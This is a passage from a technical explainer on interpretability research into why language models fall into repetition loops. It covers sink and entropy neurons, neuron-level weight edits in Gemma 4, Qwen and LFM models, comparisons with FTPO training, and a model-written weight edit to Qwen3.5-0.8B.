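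A long run of one word disturbs the first step. A head's output is an average of one vector per token, weighted by attention. In the first layer, every copy of the word supplies the same vector, because the position encoding affects only the attention weights. As an illustration, let a prompt open with five other tokens, each with ten times the attention weight of a single copy. After n copies, the opening tokens' share of the average is

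5 × 10 / (5 × 10 + n)

This share falls from 83 percent after ten copies to 5 percent after a thousand. By then the head's output is nearly the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that the difference vanishes as the number of copies goes to infinity. In Llama 2, they measured clear convergence within 500 copies.

The first layer therefore marks each repeated word as if it were the first token. The sink neurons add their large vector to all of these words, and later layers give them the attention that normally goes to the first token. In one LLaMA-1 example, the model went from "poem" to a passage about nineteenth-century America and then got stuck in an ordinary loop of sentences about industrialisation.

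The researchers found sink neurons in four models. The number of copies needed to produce a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama 3, and some words, such as "dust" in Llama 2, didn't produce one. The method they describe for marking the first token was specific to Llama 2, but the later amplification by one or two neurons was common to all four.

### A patch that keeps the repetition going

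When Yona and colleagues zeroed the sink neurons, the unusually large vectors shrank at both the first token and the repeated words. Zeroing these neurons would therefore also weaken the normal attention sink, which models need to write fluently.

Their patch is more selective. It leaves the sink neuron's activation at the first token unchanged and sets its activation at every position after the second to the value recorded at the second token. Only the first token can then become a sink. In Llama 2, the patch changes only one of the two sink neurons.

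With the patch, a model asked to repeat "company" kept repeating it. The evidence that the patch prevents drift is a set of examples like this one, and there is no success rate over many prompts. The side effects are better documented. On five standard benchmarks, Llama 2's scores changed by −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on a truthfulness test and hardly changed on the others, while Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five. The researchers call these changes negligible, but Mistral's consistent losses suggest that the patch slightly reduces performance.

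The patch suppresses one of these neurons, and the model repeats the word for longer. Someone might suppress them to stop the repetition, because they are highly active when it goes on for long.

Hiraoka and Inui's selection would probably miss sink neurons, because most of them don't respond within 30 tokens after the onset. A search that compared the start of a one-word loop with a point a thousand copies later would probably rank them near the top.

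### Separating drivers from brakes and detectors

A high-scoring neuron's direct effect on the repeated token's logit, aₙ(e · wₙ), is a quick first check on whether the neuron drives a loop or slows it down. But this check would miss the effects of both neurons described above, because an entropy neuron works through the divisor and a sink neuron works through attention in later layers.

Removing the neuron and measuring the repeated token's probability also accounts for these indirect routes. Wang and colleagues' attribution score estimates the effect of that removal. In the toy vocabulary, the entropy neuron's score is 0.74 − 0.94 = −0.20. The score is negative because the neuron lowers the repeated token's probability. Wang and colleagues kept only the neurons with the highest scores, so they would have left this one out.

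If removing a neuron leaves the probability unchanged, the neuron may be only a detector, unless other components sustain the loop without it.

Neurons that suppress repetition complicate the results of experiments that zero hundreds of neurons at once. If the top 600 neurons by activation difference include some that drive repetition and some that suppress it, the fall in loops after zeroing them all understates the drivers' effect. Researchers could test for this by splitting the list by the sign of the attribution score and zeroing each part separately. If zeroing only the neurons with positive scores stopped more loops than zeroing the whole list, the suppressing neurons had been masking part of the effect. This is a practical concern because Lazaridis and colleagues found an anti-loop neuron in Gemma 4.

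### The 2026 dispute over naming neurons

A wider dispute in late 2026 also involved the question of whether to describe a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. Many researchers had stopped treating single neurons as units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activations into cleaner features. Early that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, and they used neurons to trace how a model produces its output.

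In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. One of his examples is a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic. It also activated in apparently unrelated places, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

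*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion study, defines a neuron by its role in the computation, tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. Similarities among the texts that activate it are treated as secondary. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the study found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest.

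They also had a language model predict from a written description of a neuron whether it would be active in a passage. The model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. That test would not be enough for repetition neurons, because the description "active when text repeats" might predict neuron 2378's activity well without revealing that the neuron lowers the model's confidence.

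*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes "John" both for the password tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the name when its activation is negative, so reading its output column without the sign of the activation would suggest that it suppresses the name. Judged by their outputs, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

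In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, their follow-up on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap (2026) choose neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. A repetition neuron chosen this way would be selected for its effect on the output as well as for becoming active in a loop.

Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a related view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects models to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not into MLP neurons. If so, it may be easier to describe when a neuron is active than how later layers use its output vector.

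Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far this result generalises, since it came from one model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

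The more neurons contribute to each token, the riskier it is to attribute a loop to the few that respond to it most visibly. Ablation had a weaker effect in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B, which would fit with more neurons contributing to each token in the larger model, but inneratom-ai measured the effect on general prediction, not loops.

The choice of text also affects how selective a neuron looks. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. inneratom-ai found that neurons in these MLPs look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

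testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked for tests of neuron descriptions on unusual inputs, including gibberish and new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Long repetition is another unusual input. In ordinary documents, one could correctly describe Llama 2's sink neurons as responding to the first token, and nothing in that description would suggest that a thousand copies of "the" also activate them.

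## Editing from one to a thousand neurons in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI worked on Google's Gemma 4 models, which were further trained as assistants, unlike the base models that Hiraoka and Inui studied. They separated neurons that promote a loop from neurons that oppose it, then permanently changed the neurons' output weights.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models, four of which the EdgeRunner team edited. Three of the four, E2B, E4B and 31B, are dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of every MLP block. 31B has about 31 billion parameters. E2B and E4B have about 5 and 8 billion, but are named for their "effective" sizes of 2.3 and 4.5 billion, which leave out large lookup tables of token vectors. The fourth, 26B-A4B (26B for short), is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters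 for each token. All four have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering.

### Lists that fill up with one answer

The Gemma 4 models often loop when a prompt asks for a long factual list. In a tight loop, the model repeats the same short sequence of tokens until it reaches its length limit. While thinking about the episodes of the television series *The Wire*, for example, the 31B model could get stuck on "S1E6: The Detail ... no." In a soft loop, the model keeps numbering entries but repeats the same answer. When E2B listed the 88 constellations, about the first 47 entries were fine, but it then repeated "Volans", which made up 41 of the 88 entries.

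The loops appeared in two programs for running the models, and rewording the prompts did not remove them. A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. It divides positive logits by a fixed factor and multiplies negative ones by the same factor. A factor of at least 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases.

But a penalty also affects words that a text has good reason to repeat. With a factor of 1.30, E4B reached the token limit in 22 of 30 attempts to write a long Rust program, and at least 20 of those attempts contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model replaced the standard command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist. The 31B model wrote clean code at the same setting. A weight edit might stop the loops without this side effect, because it does not change the decoding settings.

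### The detector and the 128 runs

Lazaridis and colleagues wrote a detector with one check for each type of loop. For tight loops, it tries every possible period and looks for tokens that repeat exactly at that interval. For soft loops, it strips the numbering from each line and then looks for identical lines. This catches numbered lists stuck on one entry, which Hiraoka and Inui's ten-token rule mostly misses. A third check, for phrases that recur with small variations, found nothing in the reported runs.

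The soft-loop check can give false alarms. When the 31B model listed constellations alphabetically, it often ended its reasoning by going through the remaining letters: "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". Without their first letters, these lines are identical. In one set of 24 longer runs, the detector flagged 17 outputs from the unedited 31B model. The researchers checked them by hand and found four false alarms of this kind.

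The edits were compared by running each version of a model 128 times, using eight prompts with eight random seeds each, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. Runs were sampled at temperature 0.7 and capped at 1,536 tokens. The prompts asked for constellations, episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, Marvel films, American presidents, EU member states and noble gases.

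The four unedited models produced 51 loops in total, all on the constellations, *Firefly* and *Wire* prompts. The paper reports a 95 percent failure rate for the 31B model on the *Wire* prompt, but in this grid the model looped on that prompt in five of eight runs with thinking on and in none with thinking off.

### From one captured loop to a list of neurons

The search for neurons had four steps:

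1. Capture one run in which the model loops. The researchers used the constellations prompt for E2B, the *Firefly* prompt for E4B and 31B, and the *Wire* prompt for 26B.
2. Zero the output of each attention block and each MLP block in turn, and measure how the probability of the loop's next token changes.
3. Score the neurons in the layers that this test points to.
4. Edit the highest-ranked neurons, generate full answers on the grid and count the loops.

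The second step pointed to the MLP block in layer 18 of E4B's 42 layers and in layer 36 of 31B's 60.

The score in the third step multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient. Let aₙ(p) be the activation of neuron n at position p in the captured text, and P(p) the probability that the model gives to the loop token there. The score is

Sₙ = −Σₚ aₙ(p) × ∂ log P(p) / ∂aₙ(p)

The derivative is how fast the log probability rises as the activation rises. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the neuron currently adds to the log probability. The minus sign turns this into the estimated change from zeroing the neuron.

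If Sₙ is negative, zeroing the neuron should make the loop token less probable, so the neuron is pro-loop and a candidate for zeroing, weakening or inversion. If Sₙ is positive, the neuron is anti-loop and a candidate for amplification. Wang and colleagues' attribution score has the opposite sign, which is positive for neurons that support the repeated text.

In the toy model from the first section, the neuron at position A has an activation of 3 and adds 0.5 to the repeated token's logit per unit of activation. At a probability of 0.80, the slope of the log probability is (1 − 0.80) × 0.5 = 0.1, so the score is −3 × 0.1 = −0.3. Zeroing the neuron changes the log probability by −0.53. The estimate is too small because it uses only the slope at the starting point, and the slope steepens as the probability falls. Integrated gradients would account for the changing slope, but the score needs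 only one forward and one backward pass for all neurons.

The slope also depends on how predictable the loop token is. If its probability were 0.99997, the same neuron's score would shrink to −0.000045. Positions deep in a loop, where the next token is nearly certain, therefore add almost nothing to the sum, and most of it comes from positions where the next token is still uncertain. This makes the score suitable for finding neurons that help start a loop.

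### Why the strongest layer was the wrong place to edit E2B

In the loop captured from E2B, the model gave "Scor", the beginning of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the MLP block in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, zeroing the attention block in layer 14 lowered it almost to zero, and zeroing the MLP block in layer 15 lowered it to 0.002. No other layer mattered in this test.

Removing pro-loop neurons in layer 15 was worse than making no edit, because the model then settled on a different constellation. The researchers tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20 and counted loops in full answers. Layer 10 was the only one where editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without hurting benchmark scores. Their final edit also changes a neuron in layer 12.

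The ablation test measures which layers produce the next word once the loop has formed. Layers 13 to 15 produce "Scor", but blocking one name does not stop the model from filling the list with another. Editing the weights, by contrast, affects the whole answer, including the part before the loop, so it can change whether the list collapses.

Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that neuron 3513 in layer 10, the most important one for their edit, has a small effect at each token and that these effects add up over hundreds of tokens. For example, suppose each new entry has a 1 percent chance of starting the collapse, and the neuron raises this to 3 percent. Over 40 entries, the chance of a collapse would rise from 33 to 70 percent, although the neuron hardly changes the prediction for any one entry.

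The evidence that neuron 3513's push is small is weaker than it looks. Zeroing the neuron changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001, but the probability started at 0.99997, where even large changes in the logits barely move it. A fall to 0.99987 would mean the token's logit dropped by about 1.5, as much as it did when the neuron in the toy model was zeroed. Measuring the logit, or repeating the test before the loop has formed, would show how strong the push is.

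### The four edits

The table shows how many runs looped before and after each selected edit. Each prompt accounts for 16 of a model's 128 runs, and the five prompts missing from the table caused no loops before or after the edits.

| Model | Edit | Constellations | *Firefly* | *The Wire* | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron inverted in layer 10 and one amplified in layer 12 | 12 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 13 → 0 |
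| E4B | Three neurons removed in layer 18 | 3 → 1 | 11 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 14 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed in layer 36 | 5 → 0 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 0 | 14 → 1 |
| 26B | Three routed experts masked in layers 21 and 22 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 1 | 10 → 3 |

The researchers used this grid to choose among candidate edits, so the counts measure how well the edits fit these runs, not how well they work on new prompts. The larger dense models needed larger edits in this exploratory search, but Lazaridis and colleagues note that smaller edits might also work.

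In E4B, removing three of the 10,240 neurons in layer 18, by setting their output weights to zero, stopped most loops. The three neurons were found in a *Firefly* loop, but removing them also reduced the number of loops on the constellations prompt from three to one.

Removal worked less well in E2B. After the three strongest pro-loop neurons in layer 10 were removed, four of the 128 runs still looped, repeating constellation names that differed from seed to seed. Multiplying only the column of neuron 3513 by −1 left no loops.

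According to the paper, removing the neurons takes away only their own push toward repetition, so other neurons in the layer can still lead the model into a loop. An inverted neuron instead pushes against the loop whenever it would have pushed toward it.

The size of the change may explain much of the difference. If the three neurons add c₁, c₂ and c₃ to the push toward a loop, removing them lowers the push by c₁ + c₂ + c₃. Inverting only the first lowers it by 2c₁, because that neuron's contribution changes from c₁ to −c₁. Inverting one neuron is therefore the stronger edit whenever c₁ is larger than c₂ + c₃. With contributions of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, removing all three lowers the push by 1.5, and inverting the first lowers it by 2.0. This explanation doesn't require the remaining neurons to respond to the edit.

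Fully inverting neuron 3513 reduced performance on one benchmark. The selected version instead multiplies that neuron's column by −0.8 and triples the column of neuron 3838, an anti-loop neuron in layer 12. It also left no loops on the grid, and it reduced benchmark performance less. The one-neuron edit did much worse on new prompts.

### Neurons from two prompts in the 31B model

The 31B model's loops differed from prompt to prompt. Answers about *Firefly* often got stuck on the episode title "The Message", and answers about *The Wire* on "The Detail". When the researchers ranked the neurons in layer 36 separately for each prompt, the two top-200 lists shared 33 neurons, which is a small overlap but well above the roughly two expected by chance.

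They tried several ways of combining the rankings. This table gives the best result for each, out of 64 runs with thinking on:

| Neurons removed from layer 36 | Number removed | Runs that looped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 |
| Those near the top of both lists | 10 to 33 | 9 to 11 |
| The top 200 from each list | 367 | 6 |
| The top 1,000 for *The Wire* alone | 1,000 | 4 |
| The top 1,000 by the sum of both scores | 1,000 | 1 |
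| The top 1,000 by the higher of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| The top 1,000 for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire* | 1,062 | 0 |

The last edit is the selected one. It combines 1,100 selections, but 38 neurons are on both lists.

Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that neurons important for both prompts are not necessarily the right ones to edit, because each loop also depends on neurons of its own. In Llama 2, Wang and colleagues had instead selected only the neurons shared by several language settings.

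The comparison with the shared neurons is unfair because those edits removed at most 33 neurons, while the most successful edits removed 1,000 or more. Comparing only the edits that removed about 1,000 neurons is fairer. Removing neurons chosen from *The Wire* alone left four runs looping, while the three selections that used both prompts left one or none. This supports using both prompts, though the difference is only three or four runs.

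The fall from 14 loops to 1 may also be partly an artefact of the detector. Five of the 14 were on the constellations prompt, which the paper lists as a control for this model because it should rarely cause loops. In longer runs on this prompt, the model's check of the last letters of the alphabet caused false alarms, and the edit seems to have disrupted that check. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model completed the constellation list in five of eight runs and the edited model in one. In the edited model's other seven runs, it no longer wrote the lines for W to Z and kept correcting itself. If all five flagged runs in the grid were false alarms, the real fall would be from nine loops to one.

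### Routed experts in the 26B model

In the 26B model, most of the MLP computation takes place in routed experts. Each of the model's 30 layers has one shared MLP with 2,112 neurons, which processes every token, and 128 routed experts, which are smaller MLPs with 704 neurons each. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the eight with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs with the output of the shared MLP. A token therefore passes through 2,112 + 8 × 704 = 7,744 neurons per layer, about 27 percent of them in the shared MLP.

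The researchers first tried removing neurons from the shared MLP, as in the dense models. But removing 100 of them lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 34 percentage points, so they turned to the experts. They gave each expert E in each layer a score:

score(E) = share of loop tokens sent to E − share of pre-loop tokens sent to E

This is much closer to Hiraoka and Inui's activation-difference score than to the gradient score. Both subtract an average before the loop from an average during it, and neither uses gradients. A high-scoring expert, like a high-scoring neuron, may therefore respond to the loop without causing it.

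The expert score counts how often the router selects an expert instead of measuring activation strength, and it uses one text instead of 1,000. It also leaves out the 50 tokens on either side of the loop's start, so it covers the established loop but not its onset.

Experts 47 and 98 in layer 21 and expert 47 in layer 22 stood out. Before the loop, the router sent less than 6 percent of tokens to each of them, close to the 6.25 percent that an even split would give. Inside the loop, it sent more than 60 percent to each.

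The loop was only 11 tokens long, which weakens the evidence from this contrast. The 209 loop tokens in the sample are about 19 copies of the same phrase, so an expert that handles seven of those 11 tokens would score above 60 percent. The three experts could specialise in something else about the phrase, such as its episode title or punctuation. Scoring them on several loops would help distinguish these possibilities.

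Masking an expert sets its output to zero for every token of every prompt. Masking all three reduced the number of loops from ten to three. The whole improvement came from the *Wire* prompt, which had supplied the captured loop. Loops on that prompt fell from eight to one, while the number on the *Firefly* prompt stayed at two. This fits the result from the 31B model, where editing neurons chosen from one prompt also left some loops. Masking five or ten experts worked no better than masking three.

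The three experts contain 2,112 neurons in total, about twice the 1,062 in the 31B edit. Unlike the neurons removed from the 31B model, an expert's neurons are used only when the router selects that expert.

### Longer runs in the two larger models

A run can avoid looping and still not finish its answer. On the three difficult prompts, with thinking on, the 31B model finished about 3 of 24 answers within the grid's limit of 1,536 tokens, with or without the edit. In many of the others, the model was still correcting itself when the run ended.

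Lazaridis and colleagues therefore repeated these prompts with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. E2B and E4B finished nearly all of their answers. The larger models often went back and forth over the same uncertain fact until they ran out of tokens, which the researchers call doom looping. Some of these runs eventually settled into an exact loop, while others kept rephrasing the same doubts. For each version, the table covers 48 runs:

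| Model | Version | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | Unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 26B | Unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |

The edits reduced the number of loops in both models, but also the number of finished answers. A repetition penalty of 1.15 helped more. With the penalty alone, the 31B model finished 18 answers and the 26B model finished 29. Adding the edit raised these counts only slightly, to 20 and 32.

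The researchers argue that the models lack the facts they need, such as the title of the sixth episode of *The Wire*, and that no such edit can supply them. They also masked experts that were active when the 26B model wrote phrases such as "Let's try again". This stopped the tight loops late in its answers, but on the Pokémon prompt, which had caused no loops before, five of eight runs then got stuck on "Zapdos". They infer that these experts also help the model check facts in ordinary answers.

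## Testing the edits on new prompts and other model families

Lazaridis and colleagues had used the original runs to choose their Gemma 4 edits, so they tested the same edits, unchanged, on six new prompts. Four were reworded versions of the *Firefly*, *Wire*, constellations and Pokémon prompts, and the other two were requests for the American states and the chemical elements. Each version of a model wrote 96 answers, using eight new seeds per prompt with thinking on and eight with it off. The sampling settings and the limit of 1,536 tokens stayed the same.

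### Results on the held-out prompts

The table shows the number of runs that looped before and after each edit:

| Model and edit | Original 128 runs | Held-out 96 runs |
|---|---|---|
| E4B, three neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| E2B, one neuron inverted and one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| 26B, three experts masked | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| All four models | 51 → 6 | 46 → 12 |
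| E2B, one neuron inverted | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |

Across the four models, the edits removed 74 percent of the loops on the held-out prompts, compared with 88 percent on the original ones. E4B and 31B account for 26 of the 34 loops removed. In the 26B model, loops fell from 9 to 6, which is less than the chance variation of about four (the square root of 9 + 6).

The one-neuron edit had removed every loop in the original runs but did poorly here, stopping five of E2B's six loops and starting three new ones. If the edit made no difference overall, each of these eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 73 percent of the time.

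Four of the six prompts ask for lists the researchers had already used in their search. The test therefore shows mainly that the edits still work with new wording and new random draws, and gives less evidence about new subjects. The researchers included the prompts about states and elements mainly to check that the edits don't damage ordinary answers.

The loop counts also depend on an imperfect detector. In a blinded check of 81 outputs, human reviewers confirmed 88 percent of the loops the detector flagged, and the detector caught 82 percent of the loops the reviewers found.

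### Why 96 runs are less evidence than they seem

Runs on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. On the original grid, all 51 loops came from three of the eight prompts. A confidence interval that treats the 96 held-out runs as independent is therefore too narrow. Running eight more seeds on the *Wire* prompt, for example, adds little evidence about how the edit would work on a different list.

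Lazaridis and colleagues account for this by resampling whole prompts. They draw six prompts at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and recompute the change in loops. They do this many times and use the spread of the results as the interval.

Suppose all 18 of a model's loops came from two of the six prompts, and an edit removed every one. A random draw of six prompts with replacement misses both of them with probability (4/6)⁶, or about 9 percent. The edit appears to do nothing in those draws because there are no loops to remove, so a 95 percent interval for its effect would include zero. Resampling single runs instead would almost never produce a sample without loops, and the interval would lie far from zero. Solving this problem would take more prompts rather than more seeds.

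### Five random edits per model

The researchers also ran their five random edits per model on all the held-out prompts. Each random edit matched the selected edit in layer, operation and size. For the 26B model, each one masked two random experts in layer 21 and one in layer 22.

The selected edits beat the random ones most clearly in E4B, with thinking on or off, in E2B with thinking off, and in 31B with thinking on. In the 26B model, masking the selected experts was not distinguishable from masking random ones. E2B with thinking on also showed no distinguishable difference, but the unedited model had no loops in those 48 runs, so no edit could have reduced them.

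These controls rule out the idea that removing any three neurons from layer 18 of E4B would stop its loops. They are less informative about why the selected three work, because three random neurons are usually nearly inactive. Random neurons with activations similar to those of the selected three would be a harder test. Five draws are also few, since an edit no better than random would still beat all five one time in six.

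For the 26B model, the held-out test removes most of the case for the three experts, which already rested on the *Wire* prompt alone.

### Neuron rankings that change from loop to loop

If a fixed set of neurons drove the loops, scoring neurons on a different loop should give roughly the same ranking. Lazaridis and colleagues checked this with six recorded loops per model. The layer with the strongest effect in the layer-by-layer ablation was never the layer they had originally chosen.

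The neuron rankings hardly agreed either, even between loops on the same prompt. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.06 for E4B and 0.12 for 31B. The overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 10 percent for E4B and 21 percent for 31B.

The overlap is low but above chance, since two unrelated lists of 100 from E4B's 10,240 neurons per layer would share about one neuron. The correlation also understates the agreement among the top-scoring neurons, because it covers the whole layer, and the order of the thousands of neurons with scores near zero is mostly noise. A small group of neurons probably recurs from loop to loop, while most of each list is specific to one text.

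Ranking high on one list is therefore weak evidence that a neuron matters for loops in general. A search on another captured loop could well have led to a different edit. Comparing several such edits would show whether the three E4B neurons are special or just one of many sets that work.

### Costs in benchmarks and in finished lists

Lazaridis and colleagues ran the edited models on five benchmarks of instruction following, truthfulness, school science and mathematics, with thinking on and off. Scores for 31B changed by at most about one percentage point. Scores for E4B and 26B fell by at most about one point, and some rose by up to two. They found no statistically detectable decline in any of the four models.

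Edits to E2B lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by different amounts depending on their form. Fully inverting neuron 3513 lowered the score by 2.6 points, the selected two-neuron edit by 0.7, and an edit that inverted three neurons and amplified three others by 3.0.

The one-neuron edit made E2B's lists worse in a way that short benchmark answers are unlikely to show. On the held-out prompts, the average number of different items per answer fell from 50.4 to 45.8, and the number of answers that ended before the token limit fell from 90 to 81 of 96. Counting only loops would show a small improvement, even though the answers became shorter and were less often complete.

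A strong repetition penalty of 1.30 had corrupted E4B's code with invented commands. The researchers also had the model write the long Rust program 60 times with three neurons removed, half of those times with a mild penalty of 1.15. None of the programs contained the invented commands.

The smaller models kept their gains in longer runs on the original difficult prompts. With thinking on and at least 4,096 tokens available, loops fell from 6 to 1 of 24 runs in E2B and from 6 to 0 in E4B. In the larger models, endless self-correction had replaced many of the loops. This can't be seen in the held-out runs, because they stop at 1,536 tokens and the detector does not flag a model that is still rephrasing its doubts at that point. Some of the drop from 13 loops to 3 in 31B may therefore come from answers that would never have finished.

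### How the claim changed between June and August

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lazaridis and colleagues wrote that the edits eliminated loops at normal lengths in all four models and that the mechanism was localised enough to edit in isolation. They said they had validated their procedure on a held-out grid of prompts and seeds, but they had used the grid's results to choose the edits.

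The August version treats the original grid as development data and adds the held-out prompts, the random edits and the comparison of rankings. It claims success for the single inverted neuron only on the prompts and seeds used to select it, and states that the method "does not identify a universal loop circuit". The introduction still calls the results a strong proof of concept for eliminating loops, a description that fits the E4B results much better than the 26B results.

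In the June version, the researchers also predicted that the procedure would transfer directly to other language models, even if the neurons differed. In August, they reported tests on two models from other families.

### Inverting 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B

Prompts that make Gemma loop may not make other models loop, so the researchers searched for prompts that did in the training data of Antidoom, a method the company Liquid AI developed to reduce loops. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B looped in 200 of 1,782 answers when run at a temperature of 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding, with up to 4,000 new tokens.

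The best edit on a first set of 32 prompts zeroed 30 neurons in layer 12. Inverting 100 neurons in the same layer did better on 108 further prompts, reducing loops from 58 to 37. The researchers then tested this second edit, without changing it, on 400 new prompts.

They compared it with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the training step in Antidoom. FTPO builds training pairs at the points where loops begin and teaches the model to prefer a different next token there. The researchers trained one version until it reached a preset success threshold and another for a full pass through 10,777 pairs. They also counted loops with both their own detector and Antidoom's:

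| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, own detector | Loops, Antidoom detector | Loops stopped | New loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74 | 181 | – | – |
| 100 neurons inverted | 42 | 104 | 111 | 34 |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 181 | 0 |
| FTPO, full pass | 23 | 26 | 165 | 10 |

The last two columns use the Antidoom detector. It found more than twice as many loops in the unedited Qwen model as the researchers' own detector did, because it also catches long repeated passages. In the typical case that only Antidoom flagged, the text repeated every 322 characters, while the researchers' check for exact repeats only covers repeats of up to 40 tokens. The edit removed about 43 percent of the loops by either detector's count.

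The edit also caused loops in 34 of the 219 answers that had not looped before. Changing the weights alters the model's output even on prompts where nothing was wrong, and some of the new answers loop. The net reduction in looping is too large to be due to chance, but the edit would sometimes give worse answers to a user whose prompts already worked.

FTPO with early stopping has a large advantage over the edit in the table, but a smaller one when counting answers that ended on their own. It stopped 181 loops, of which 68 became finished answers and 113 still reached the token limit. The edit stopped 111 loops, of which 57 became finished answers. Some of the unfinished answers may have been productive reasoning that was cut off by the token limit, and others may have been self-correction without exact repetition.

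Training for the full pass reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88 to 15 percent. The version stopped early scored 90 percent, and the edited model scored 95 percent. The edited model also improved by four to six points on three tests of reading and common sense. Its gains more plausibly came from reduced looping than from new knowledge, because the benchmarks ran with thinking on and an answer that loops before its conclusion earns no credit.

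In Gemma E4B, by contrast, removing neurons worked better than FTPO. The researchers trained the model with the same pipeline, which produced only 2,076 usable pairs for it. On the held-out prompts, training stopped four loops but started four new ones, so the model still looped in 18 of 96 runs. Removing three neurons had reduced the number of loops from 18 to 2. Neither approach is therefore better in every model, although more training pairs might have helped FTPO in E4B.

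Neuron rankings were even less stable in Qwen than in Gemma. Their average correlation between loops was 0.02 in the edited layer.

### A small test in LFM2.5

The search found only 27 loops in 4,992 answers from LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Liquid AI, so only nine runs were left for the held-out test. Zeroing 100 neurons in layer 14 reduced loops from four to one, and no new ones appeared.

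Three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). Editing five random sets of 100 neurons left between one and four loops, so one random set did as well as the selected neurons. Editing the selected neurons also lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by 6.4 points. Lazaridis and colleagues treat the result as a sign that such an edit is feasible, not as evidence that they found the neurons responsible.

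### An edit that a language model wrote

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT had one language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, directly edit the weights of another, Qwen3.5-0.8B (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). They call this weight-space programming and described it in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. According to 凤凰网科技's *GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (2026), Astra could read and write the weights in a Python environment and try out practice problems from two mathematics training sets.

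With thinking on, this small model tends to keep rechecking its work until it runs out of tokens. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration by a separate team, shows where Astra made its changes. The edit changes 131,072 weights, about 0.016 percent of the total, in the output columns of 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19 (of 24, counting from 0). That is 2,048 weights per neuron, or 1,024 if each layer has 64 edited neurons.

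Astra looked for a direction in the residual stream associated with loops and subtracted it from these columns. If d is that direction and cₙ is the amount subtracted for neuron n, the neuron's contribution changes as follows:

aₙwₙ → aₙwₙ − aₙcₙd

The neuron still adds its usual vector, but it now also adds a component along d in proportion to its activation. Unlike zeroing or inversion, this edit changes the neuron's contribution only along d.

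On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the share of runs that hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens fell from 93.0 to 33.1 percent, and accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The model could have become more accurate just by finishing more often, without getting better at mathematics. Hitting the limit is also a looser measure of repetition than a loop detector, because it includes long reasoning that never repeats.

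### What the edited neurons do during a loop

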